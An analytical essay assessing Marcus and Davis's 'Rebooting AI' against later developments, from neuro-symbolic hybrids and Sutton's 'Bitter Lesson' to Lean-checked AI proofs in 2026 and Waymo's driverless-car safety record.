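Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. Marcus doesn't specify f, so the formula only distinguishes the ingredients. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a, so everything else would have to come from e.

In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning, Marcus listed ten things that might need to be built in, including representations of objects, operations over variables, and causality. LeCun said none of them had to be innate. Marcus later noticed he had forgotten to include time.

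Marcus's best counterexample is LeCun's own invention, the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. The network therefore responds in much the same way to a cat in the left corner as to one in the right, without having to learn this from examples. LeCun had also written that networks generalise better with more built-in knowledge.

Some built-in structure clearly helps, but Marcus calls it an open question whether machines need the same structure as infants. A baby ibex that learned to walk on a cliff by trial and error could fall to its death, whereas a computer program can fail millions of times in simulation and read more text than any child will ever hear. Research on infants shows that a learner with built-in structure can get by with little data. That is a good reason to try building structure into machines, but it can't show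 that a machine with vastly more data would fail without it.

Marcus makes a similar point when he defends symbols. He says machines could use them even if brains turned out not to, just as computers do arithmetic with chips that people don't have. By the same reasoning, machines may be able to do without some things that people have.

### The recipe

Near the end of Rebooting AI, Marcus and Davis give what they call their recipe for common sense and, eventually, general intelligence. It has five parts:

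1. Build systems that can represent time, space and causality, along with the basics of physical objects, people and their interactions.
2. Put these frameworks into an architecture that can hold every other kind of knowledge and that handles abstraction, compositionality and individuals.
3. Develop ways of reasoning with knowledge that is complex, uncertain and incomplete.
4. Connect all this to perception, physical action and language, and use it to build cognitive models of the world.
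5. Add a learning system that uses everything the machine already knows, fits what it learns into that knowledge, and learns from any source, including books, videos, conversation and direct teaching.

Marcus and Davis call their plan "a tall order" but say "it's what has to be done." Their plan puts learning last, whereas deep learning begins with it. They think a machine learns much more from a video of someone pouring tea if it already knows that cups and people are separate things and that liquids need containers.

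Marcus and Davis have worked out a small piece of the first step. With a colleague, Noah Frazier-Logue, they wrote logical statements about containers, for example that objects don't overlap in space and that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. None of the statements is about kettles, but from rules like these and a kettle's shape, a robot might work out that water can leave only through the spout when the lid is on. It could do this even for a Victorian kettle with a concealed spout. When GPT-2 was given a sentence to complete about where the water could come out, it produced "the top half of the kettle".

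The statements came from people, however, as Cyc's did, and Marcus knew of no system that could learn them.

### The Next Decade in AI

In *The Next Decade in AI*, published five months after the book, Marcus (2020) turns the book's recipe into a four-step research programme: a hybrid architecture, a large store of partly innate knowledge, better reasoning, and ways to build cognitive models automatically. He quotes the recipe in full and sees no reason to change it, but he puts the hybrid architecture first, so learning is part of the system from the beginning.

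He also explains more specifically why the hybrid needs symbols. Suppose engineers train a simple neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, so that it returns 0010 for 0010 and 1010 for 1010. It then copies 1100 correctly, but given 1111, it typically returns 1110. Every number in its training ended in 0, so the part of the network responsible for the last digit learned to always output 0.

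People immediately recognize the identity rule, f(x) = x. A conventional program would apply it to any number by storing the input in a variable and returning it. Marcus argues that operations over variables are the only known way to handle abstract knowledge reliably.

The example uses an old and simple type of network, and Marcus acknowledges that the result depends on how one sets up the problem. Experiments by Yang and by Li and Webb showed that later networks learned something much like variables when their training was varied enough. Marcus had allowed for this, writing that if a successful network's parts turned out to correspond to symbol manipulation, the result would be a victory for both neural networks and symbols. He later made the same point in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, writing that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid".

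That position is consistent, but it makes the recipe less useful as practical advice, because engineers don't have to design the machinery for symbols if training can produce it. Marcus replied in Noema that either symbol manipulation or something undiscovered that makes it learnable must be innate. This must be true in the loosest sense, since every network has some initial design, but engineers can no longer use it to decide what to build in.

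### The neuro-symbolic concept learner

One of the hybrids that Marcus and Davis cite with approval is a program that answers questions about pictures of coloured blocks, which Mao, Gan and colleagues presented in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019). If the question is "How many cubes are behind the sphere?", it works like this:

1. A neural network finds the objects in the picture and represents each one as a vector.
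2. Another neural network translates the question into a short program: find the sphere, find the objects behind it, keep the cubes and count them.
3. A symbolic program carries out these instructions on the list of objects.

To decide whether an object is a cube, the system compares a vector for the object's shape with a vector it has learned for "cube":

P(cube) = σ((cos(shape, cube) − γ) / τ)

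The function σ converts any number into a probability, and γ and τ are constants. The probability is one half when the cosine equals γ and rises towards 1 as the vectors become more alike. Because the symbolic program works with these probabilities instead of a plain yes or no, the training procedure can trace an error in the final answer back to the vectors and adjust them.

Mao and colleagues trained the system on pictures, questions and answers, without labels showing which objects were red or which program was the right translation of a question. They found it essential to start with easy questions about single objects, then move on to questions about where objects were in relation to each other, and only later to complicated ones.

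They tested it on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures with 70,000 training images, and compared it with neural networks including MAC and TbD:

| System | Accuracy with all the training images | Accuracy with a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| Concept learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |

The concept learner also did better on unfamiliar cases. After training on scenes with fewer than six objects and on simpler questions, it got 98.8 per cent right on a test that included larger scenes and harder questions, compared with 91.9 per cent for the best competing model. The test was a little easier than it sounds, because the part that translates questions had already trained on the full range of questions.

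These impressive results come from the features that Marcus and Davis recommend. The system keeps a separate record for each object and builds the meaning of a question out of its parts. But Mao and colleagues had designed the operations, such as filtering and counting, and programmed how to carry them out, so the system only had to learn what words like "red" and "behind" meant, not how to reason about blocks. They had also pretrained the object finder on 4,000 pictures with the objects marked.

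The system did about as well as ordinary neural networks on photographs of real scenes. It also did not represent time, cause or human intentions, which are most of what the recipe starts with. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) presents the same tests as evidence for a broader approach to building agents.

### Goals without a method

The recipe gives engineers little guidance on how to follow it. "Develop powerful reasoning techniques," for example, restates a problem that AI researchers had been working on for sixty years. Marcus acknowledges this. He compares saying that the right system is a hybrid to saying that a web browser should be written in a general-purpose programming language, and adds, "Great, and true, and ... now what?" He also says that quickly finding the right piece of knowledge for a particular situation, among a vast number of irrelevant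 ones, is essentially an unsolved problem.

His defence is that the recipe was meant to redirect research, which doesn't require a finished design. Companies had spent enormous sums on networks that learned nearly everything from data, and comparatively little on hybrids, so nobody knew what hybrids could do with the same support. That is a fair argument for funding hybrids but a poor one for calling them necessary, which would require evidence that the alternative will fail.

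The recipe also gives researchers no way to tell whether they are making progress. The parts depend on one another, so a team could work on frameworks for time and space for ten years before finding out whether the frameworks help a robot, and Cyc's staff were in roughly that position for much longer.

### Dreyfus's objection

Meverel likes the book's criticisms but thinks its solution rests on the mistaken assumption that people understand the world by building a model of it out of explicit facts. For an opposing view, Meverel recommends *What Computers Still Can't Do* by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to explain the failures of early AI.

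Dreyfus argued that people handle everyday situations mainly through skill, without consulting facts. A person who enters a room knows how to use the chairs and how far to stand from other people, but can't list everything this involves. Writing it down as rules doesn't help, because each rule needs other rules to determine when it applies, and those need more rules.

Meverel adds that everyday concepts have no exact boundaries. Intelligent people can disagree about whether buying a friend a martini on the friend's birthday counts as a birthday party, and nobody can prove the answer as they would prove a theorem. Marcus and Davis likewise ask whether the Soviet invasion of Finland was part of the Second World War.

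Vagueness is the easier problem to answer. The recipe includes reasoning with uncertain knowledge, and Marcus insists that machines must handle statements with exceptions, such as "mosquitoes carry malaria", which people know to be true even though only a small fraction of mosquitoes carry it. The concept learner can likewise treat an object as probably a cube.

Dreyfus's point about skill is harder to answer. It applies strongly to Cyc and to the container rules, and it plausibly explains why such projects never seem to be finished. It largely doesn't apply to neural networks, and neither does Meverel's point about messes. Anyone convinced by Dreyfus should therefore be more hopeful about the networks that Marcus and Davis criticise than about the symbolic half of their hybrid.

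Meverel doesn't draw that conclusion. He thinks no algorithm can understand anything, and he predicted that questions like the one about Mr. Thompson's pocket would be beyond algorithms "tomorrow, and tomorrow, and tomorrow". That prediction looks rash now that a language model has answered almost four fifths of a set of questions about whole novels.

### The bitter lesson

Six months before the book appeared, Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued against its central proposal in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have always ended up beating methods that rely on human knowledge.

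Sutton gives four examples. In chess, researchers tried to program in human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

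Sutton sees the same pattern each time. Building in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off. Computing gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it takes over. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, above all search and learning. He warns against building in simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". Marcus and Davis's list of what to build in includes space, objects and people.

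The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He points out that people designed convolution into image networks, and that making a network learn it would take far more computing. He also describes a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in any light. Engineers could collect more pictures to teach the network this, but Brooks says that would only move the human work somewhere else.

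He is right that the work doesn't disappear, but some kinds of work can be reused more widely than others. Engineers can design a network once and train it on many subjects, while someone who writes rules about kettles has to write new ones for umbrellas.

Marcus argues that Sutton's examples are all closed-ended tasks, such as games and recognising objects, while common sense is open-ended. No amount of practice at Go prepares a machine for an emergency like Apollo 13, when engineers had to improvise an air filter for a damaged spacecraft. Marcus also gave GPT-2 a story about someone who had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up. When asked where the clothes were, GPT-2 answered, "at my mom's house."

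The distinction made sense in early 2020, and it led Marcus to predict that waiting for reasoning to emerge from larger collections of text would be "like waiting for a miracle". Larger language models have since become far better at open-ended questions, including many that he and Davis had used as evidence, so he relied on the distinction too heavily. But the models' answers are still inconsistent, which gives him some support, because he had predicted unreliable answers as well as wrong ones.

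Sutton and Marcus also disagree less about what to build than it first appears. For example, each could cite the Go program AlphaGo as support for his view. Sutton sees its search through possible moves as a general method that uses a lot of computing, while Marcus sees it as symbolic machinery that people built in.

The concept learner's results fit Sutton's pattern quite well. Its built-in structure gave it a very large advantage when training images were scarce, but almost none on the standard test once competing systems had all 70,000 images. Marcus and Davis could answer that household robots will often have too few examples, since nobody can stage every way a guest might drop a glass.

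## Did later progress come from hybrids or from larger networks?

Marcus and Davis wanted researchers to build hybrids, while Sutton expected general methods with more computing power to win. Both sides have since cited some of the same programs as evidence, partly because people use the word "hybrid" for three different things:

- **Built-in symbols:** engineers divide the work between neural networks and symbolic programs, and the system needs both to produce an answer. The concept learner, which used networks to find coloured blocks and a symbolic program to count them, is an example.
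- **Tool use:** a network does most of the work but can call an ordinary program, such as a calculator or a code interpreter.
- **Checking:** a network produces an answer, and a symbolic program tests whether it is right.

Marcus and Davis propose building frameworks for time, space and causality into a system's architecture, which calls for built-in symbols. Giving a language model a calculator doesn't build any of this into its architecture.

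But Marcus and Davis also used "hybrid" more loosely. In Communications of the ACM, they count web search engines, Siri and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson as hybrids. MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology’s future* (2020) records Marcus giving Google Search as an example in a public debate in March 2020. Google Search uses a store of facts to work out whether "Paris" means the city in France, the one in Texas or Paris Hilton, and a neural network to find synonyms. So Marcus did not invent the broad meaning later to claim credit for language models with tools. But the broad meaning is a problem because it also covers Siri, which Marcus and Davis had used as an example of a machine that didn't understand.

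Marcus's opponent in the debate, Danny Lange of the game-software company Unity, rejected hybrids altogether. He compared imitating the human mind to trying to speed up eighteenth-century transport by building a mechanical horse. Lange thought the real disagreement was about whether engineers give a system its intelligence or the system learns it. That is a more useful question than whether a system contains any symbols, because all software does.

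### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a symbolic search program. A Go player often has more than two hundred legal moves, so no computer can examine every way a game might continue. AlphaGo used one network to estimate how likely a strong player was to choose each move, and another to estimate who would win from a given position.

The search program knew the rules and built a tree of possible continuations. It worked in rounds. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly chose the move with the highest value of

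Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result so far of continuations that begin with the move, and P is the probability the network gave the move. N is how many times the search has passed through the position, n is how many times it has tried this move there, and c is a constant. The search tries moves with a high P early. As n grows, the second term shrinks, and the search keeps returning to the move only if the results are good.

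When the search reached a new position, the other network scored it. AlphaGo averaged this score with the result of a game played out quickly from that position, and used the average to update Q for every move that led to it. After many thousands of rounds, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

DeepMind measured how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned entirely by playing against itself. With search, it scored a rating of 5,185. The network alone scored 3,055, below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four, so a lead of more than 2,000 means winning practically every game.

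Marcus and Davis were therefore right to write that victory in Go required tree search as well as deep learning. DeepMind also used the search to help train the network, adjusting the network's probabilities to match the moves the search selected.

AlphaGo Zero is also good evidence for Sutton and Lange. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games or strategy, and it became far stronger than the version that had started from human games. DeepMind built in a general way of looking ahead, not knowledge about what makes a good move. But looking ahead depended on knowing exactly which moves were legal and what each would do to the board, and nobody can specify the equivalent for a robot waiter in a crowded room.

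### Geometry and the Mathematical Olympiad

The clearest success for built-in symbols since the book is AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024. Its symbolic engine applies rules of geometry to the facts in a problem until it reaches the desired conclusion or can deduce nothing new. If it hasn't reached the conclusion, a language model adds an element to the figure, such as a point, and the engine runs again.

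For example, suppose sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model might add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can prove that they are congruent and therefore that the angles at B and C are equal.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. Its symbolic engine solved 14 without the language model, and 18 with human-written rules for adding points to the diagram. GPT-4 on its own solved none. The language model had learned from about 100 million examples generated by the symbolic engine, so the result depended on both parts.

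DeepMind's AlphaProof, from July 2024, relied instead on a proof checker. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. A language model suggested steps and Lean rejected the invalid ones. DeepMind then trained the model further on the proofs that passed. AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Unlike the students, the systems had people translate the problems into formal language for them and took up to three days on some solutions.

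Progress does not seem to have depended on such symbolic parts, because language models did well without them. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a language model attempt the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Human markers graded the proofs, and both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold.

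The problems change every year, so the seven extra points don't measure progress precisely. Still, only a year later, general-purpose language models without a proof checker had matched and probably overtaken specialised systems that had one. This is very hard to reconcile with the view that networks need built-in symbols for abstract reasoning.

It doesn't show that size alone was enough either. The 2025 models had also been trained to produce long chains of reasoning, with rewards for good ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much this training can matter when it released R1-Zero in January 2025. The starting model solved 15.6 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American contest, and a network of the same size solved 71 per cent after the further training.

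A simple program awarded most of R1-Zero's rewards by comparing its final answers with the correct ones. Although one could call the system a kind of hybrid because of this checking during training, the answer key contained no methods for solving the problems. The network had to find those itself, so Lange would say that it had learned its intelligence.

### The same model with and without tools

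A language model uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format. To multiply two long numbers, for instance, it writes a line of code. An ordinary program runs the code and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues writing. The model determines when to call the tool and how to use the result.

In the summer of 2023, Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested this arrangement on 105 new problems in mathematics and science. They gave GPT-4 access to either a code interpreter or the answer engine WolframAlpha. The tools helped significantly, but GPT-4 often failed to put a problem in a form the tool could use, so even a perfectly reliable symbolic tool could give a useless answer.

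By 2025 companies were publishing scores for the same model with and without tools. OpenAI released the first three rows below for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and xAI released the last for Grok 4:

| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | AIME 2025, school mathematics | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| o4-mini | AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| o3 | Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | 20.3% | 24.9% |
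| Grok 4 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.4% | 38.6% |

In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus says the leading companies are quietly moving towards hybrids after years of disparaging them. The figures partly support him. Tools removed most of the remaining errors in mathematics and raised Grok 4's exam score by half. However, the tools used on the exam included web search, and looking up a fact is different from reasoning with symbols. In mathematics, o3 already solved almost nine problems in ten without tools. Further training had raised DeepSeek's score on the previous year's contest by 55 percentage points, while giving o3 a code interpreter added fewer than ten.

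### Coding agents

Tools matter more in programming, because neither people nor models can be sure that a long program works without running it. A coding agent is a language model inside a harness, an ordinary program that lets the model read files, change them and run tests. If a test fails, the harness passes the error message to the model, which tries another change.

In spring 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's agent Claude Code leaked, Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic. He pointed to a 3,167-line piece of the harness with 486 branch points. He described it as largely one big if-then conditional that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky would have recognised. In May, he added on X that Claude Code had 53 symbolic tools and half a million lines of symbolic code, and called its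 success "complete vindication".

Claude Code combines a neural network with a harness, and it would be much less useful without the harness. But nearly all software contains if-then statements. If they were enough to make Claude Code the kind of hybrid Marcus and Davis proposed, a chatbot whose website checks passwords would be one too. The harness can run a test, but it contains no theory of what the program is for.

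Marcus's claim about scaling also doesn't fit the timing. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. *November Inflection* (2026), on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, dates the key moment to that November, when Anthropic combined Claude Code with a new model, Opus 4.5. It quotes another programmer, Simon Willison, who thought the models had improved gradually until they crossed an invisible line and could solve much harder coding problems.

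A better way to separate the two contributions is to keep the harness the same and change the model. The team behind SWE-bench, a test made of real problems from open-source software projects, did this with a harness whose core is about a hundred lines long. It lets a model run commands on a computer and little else. GPT-4o, from 2024, solved about 22 per cent of the problems, and Opus 4.5 solved about 74 per cent. Some of the solutions may have leaked into the newer model's training data, but that would be an effect of training, not of the harness.

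The harness makes the work possible, and better networks account for most of the improvement. A large, carefully designed harness may well help further, but a good coding agent evidently doesn't need half a million lines of symbolic code.

### What the network finds and what Lean adds

In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, some with the proof checker Lean and some without it. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot. Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Because people checked the proof, this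 success did not depend on a symbolic checker.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October shows the division of labour in cases where there is one. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must set n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition mentions three switches, for example "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, no method could avoid this exponential growth, because there is some fixed number c greater than zero such that every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps.

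As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps whose main factor is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The O hides a constant, but the square root of log n grows faster than log log n, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n. However small c is, the exponent falls below cn for a large enough puzzle, so the hypothesis is false.

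Anthropic reached the same result independently. According to its paper *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic also released a Lean version of the proof. Lean established that the argument was valid, but it didn't suggest the algorithm, and a proof checker has no built-in criteria for what would make a good one.

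Checking proofs in Lean is valuable because it catches mistakes such as sign errors. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts earlier in October, solving 372 major open problems. Fewer than half came with Lean code. By mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of the manuscripts without it because of a sign error, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard.

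However, Lean can verify only the statement it receives, so somebody has to check that it is the intended theorem. Buzzard gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that, for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. About 38 of OpenAI's Lean files proved something other than the main theorem of the accompanying paper, often an intermediate result.

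The algorithm in OpenAI's Lean proof is slightly slower than the one in its paper but still fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the formal statement and found it correct. He also calculated that the paper's algorithm just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and conditions. People solving such puzzles will go on using a classical symbolic method called conflict-driven clause learning. It guesses a setting, follows the consequences and, when it reaches a contradiction, records a new condition to avoid repeating the mistake. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, expects the new algorithm never to beat this method in practice.

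A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that a fluid's predicted speed becomes infinite. OpenAI also certified the proof in Lean, as Scientific American reported. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean argument does not correspond to the one in ordinary language. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but readers cannot assume that Lean has checked the English proof.

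### When the checker is indispensable

The Navier–Stokes proof had a version in ordinary language, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about the pattern of the prime numbers, relied much more heavily on Lean. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the code the next day.

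Nobody could have checked a proof of that length by reading it. Even a model that made one mistake in every million lines would have made 17, and any of them could have invalidated the proof. Alpöge also spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore the best recent case for a hybrid, although the symbolic part is a checker and the hybrid includes a mathematician.

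Tools can also help with discovery. In an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found a new lower bound for a related problem. By Anthropic's account, it first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. It then coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and made thousands of numerical checks. A model that can test a guess against known values in a second can reject bad ideas much faster than one that has to reason through each.

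The network wrote those scripts, though, and decided what to test. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was similar. It took a team of agents just under two weeks and about six billion tokens, and Anthropic says the proof closely followed Andrew Wiles's original. The agents supplied the formal steps and Lean checked them, whereas people at Cyc in the 1980s had to supply the formal statements by hand.

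### Who was vindicated?

Marcus can reasonably claim partial credit. In May 2026, he replied on X to someone who thought he saw harnesses and tools as a failure. Marcus said he saw them as "absolute vindication" of his view that neurosymbolic tools had to be part of the solution, and that people would soon forget they had ever argued otherwise. Some people had argued otherwise, including Lange in 2020. Companies now routinely give their models code interpreters, and mathematicians want Lean proofs, so anyone who thought that a network should do everything by itself was wrong about how people would use one.

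Sutton's view has held up better on how the networks would gain their abilities. The models learned to write proofs, use tools and plan long tasks mainly through training and computing power, rather than through an understanding of objects, time or cause built in by engineers. The symbol-like mechanisms that researchers have found inside language models also came from training.

Fortnow, who was not a party to the quarrel, noted in 2022 that machine learning failed at simple arithmetic and suggested combining it with symbolic mathematical tools. He dreamed of an AI system that could fill in the details of his proofs and verify them, but he thought it was a long way off. He now writes that he "failed to imagine" models finding the proofs themselves within five years. Machine learning was combined with symbolic tools, as he had suggested, but the networks also learned to find proofs, which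 he had expected people to keep doing.

The evidence therefore supports hybrids that combine networks with tools and programs that check their output. It also supports built-in symbols in games and geometry, where people can write down exact rules, though even in Olympiad mathematics general-purpose networks soon succeeded without them. It barely supports the hybrid that Marcus and Davis called for, with common sense built into the architecture, because none of these successes came from such a system.

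Marcus partly accepts this. In his article on Claude Code, he calls neurosymbolic AI only the starting point of the programme he set out in 2020, and says the steps on knowledge, reasoning and models of the world are still to come. He may be right that machines need those steps to become trustworthy. But tools and checkers are poor evidence for that claim, since they work best where an answer can be checked by running code or by formal proof. A household robot has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for decisions such as whether to fetch the broom.

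## What would make AI trustworthy, and how have the book's examples fared?

Engineers can make a machine's mistakes rarer and less harmful even when nobody can prove its decisions correct, as with the household robot and its broom. Marcus and Davis thought common sense would help, but they also wanted AI developers to copy the habits of people who build lifts, cars and aircraft. In the extract from Rebooting AI printed in The Economist, they complain that developers too often settle for code that works immediately. AI companies rarely did anything like the deliberate crashes and harsh-climate tests that carmakers use.

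### Margins, backups and brakes

Good engineers leave a margin for error. If they expect a lift to carry no more than half a ton, they make sure it can carry five. Marcus and Davis want the same for software. If 99.9999 per cent accuracy would be good enough for a driverless car's pedestrian detector, its developers should aim for 99.99999 per cent.

Over a million encounters with pedestrians, a detector that is 99.9999 per cent correct makes one mistake on average and has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one. Adding another nine, for 99.99999 per cent, cuts the average to a tenth of a mistake and the chance of making any to about 10 per cent. If a fleet drove 270 million miles and met one pedestrian per mile, the first detector would average 270 mistakes and the second 27.

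A lift engineer can add a safety margin by using a thicker cable, because the strength of steel is well known. Marcus and Davis acknowledge that AI developers had no equivalent, since they could not design a network to a chosen error rate or guarantee that it would stay within one. Reliability also depends on conditions, as with the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which worked in warm weather but failed at a cold launch.

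Since engineers can't foresee every failure, they also add backups. A bicycle has two brakes, and the space shuttle had five computers. Marcus and Davis think a driverless car should have both cameras and LIDAR, which measures distances with lasers.

Suppose a camera and a LIDAR each miss one obstacle in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But if a tenth of the failures come from something that affects both, such as thick fog, both miss it about once in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Adding more sensors with the same weakness would hardly help. The shuttle's designers guarded against a shared weakness in its five computers by having a separate team write different software for the fifth, so that one programming error could not disable them all. Marcus and Davis call the computers identical, which is true only of the hardware.

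When the backups fail too, a fail-safe should prevent complete disaster. San Francisco's cable cars, for example, have an emergency brake that jams a steel wedge into the slot in the track. Marcus and Davis would also keep untested algorithms away from systems such as the power grid, and design AI so that people can maintain it for years.

Most of this doesn't require a machine to understand anything, but choosing a safe way to fail sometimes does. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side impact, so the car pulled over, which would have been the cautious response to a side impact, and dragged her about twenty feet. Stopping can also be unsafe. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi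 Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that a driverless car in Arizona stopped on the foot of a teenager who was getting out, and stayed there.

### How many miles are enough?

Marcus told The Economist that nobody had sound tools for validating machine learning. Developers tried a system in a range of circumstances, he said, and if it worked, they hoped it would work in others. He thought explanations of a program's decisions were partly "a bandage" on this problem, useful for finding out why the program makes mistakes when nobody can prevent them.

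Testing on the road is slow because deaths are rare. If a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the true rate were 3/n deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be about 5 per cent. So after n miles without a death, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt looked up the rate for human drivers while he was talking to Marcus and found 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car is at least that safe, a company would need

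3 ÷ (1.25 ÷ 100,000,000) = 240,000,000

miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 380 million miles, and two would raise it to about 500 million.

The formula also assumes that the miles are all alike. A million miles in sunny Phoenix are little evidence of how a car will drive in snow, and companies keep changing the software, so the early miles may not reflect how the current version drives.

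Crashes that injure somebody are far more common than fatal ones, so comparing them shows a difference in safety much sooner. Companies can also get evidence sooner through simulation. Waymo, a driverless-car company with the same parent as Google, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and Waymo built the test itself.

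### Nvidia's network and Waymo's modules

In Communications of the ACM, Marcus and Davis compare the reliability of two designs for driving systems. In 2016 the chipmaker Nvidia trained a single network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. Waymo divided the work into parts, such as perceiving the surroundings, predicting what other road users would do and deciding how to respond. Marcus and Davis report that Nvidia's system could only keep to its lane and usually needed a human driver to intervene after a few hours. Waymo's could change lanes and find its way across a city, and they report that it ran for thousands of hours between interventions.

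The last figure looks too high, since Marcus's own estimate of 10,000 miles between interventions comes to only 400 hours at 25 miles an hour. The comparison is also unequal, because Nvidia's system was a research demonstration, while Waymo had been working on its cars since 2009. The gap between them therefore can't show how much modules contributed.

The designs have since become harder to tell apart. In December 2025 Waymo described its software as a large model that its engineers can train end to end but that still represents objects and roads explicitly. A separate program checks the model's proposed route. Tesla moved closer to Nvidia's approach in 2024, when it replaced most of its handwritten driving code with an end-to-end network.

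In 2019 Marcus and Davis guessed that a finished driverless car was a decade or so away. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Whether their guess was too pessimistic depends on what counts as finished. Marcus told Rutt he meant a car that could take him from one point to another the way Uber does. Waymo now offers that within its service areas. But he also called this "level 5", the engineers' term for a car that can drive itself in all conditions, and no such car exists yet.

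### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities, regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
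| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

This works out at 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison depends on some judgement, because police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes and Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

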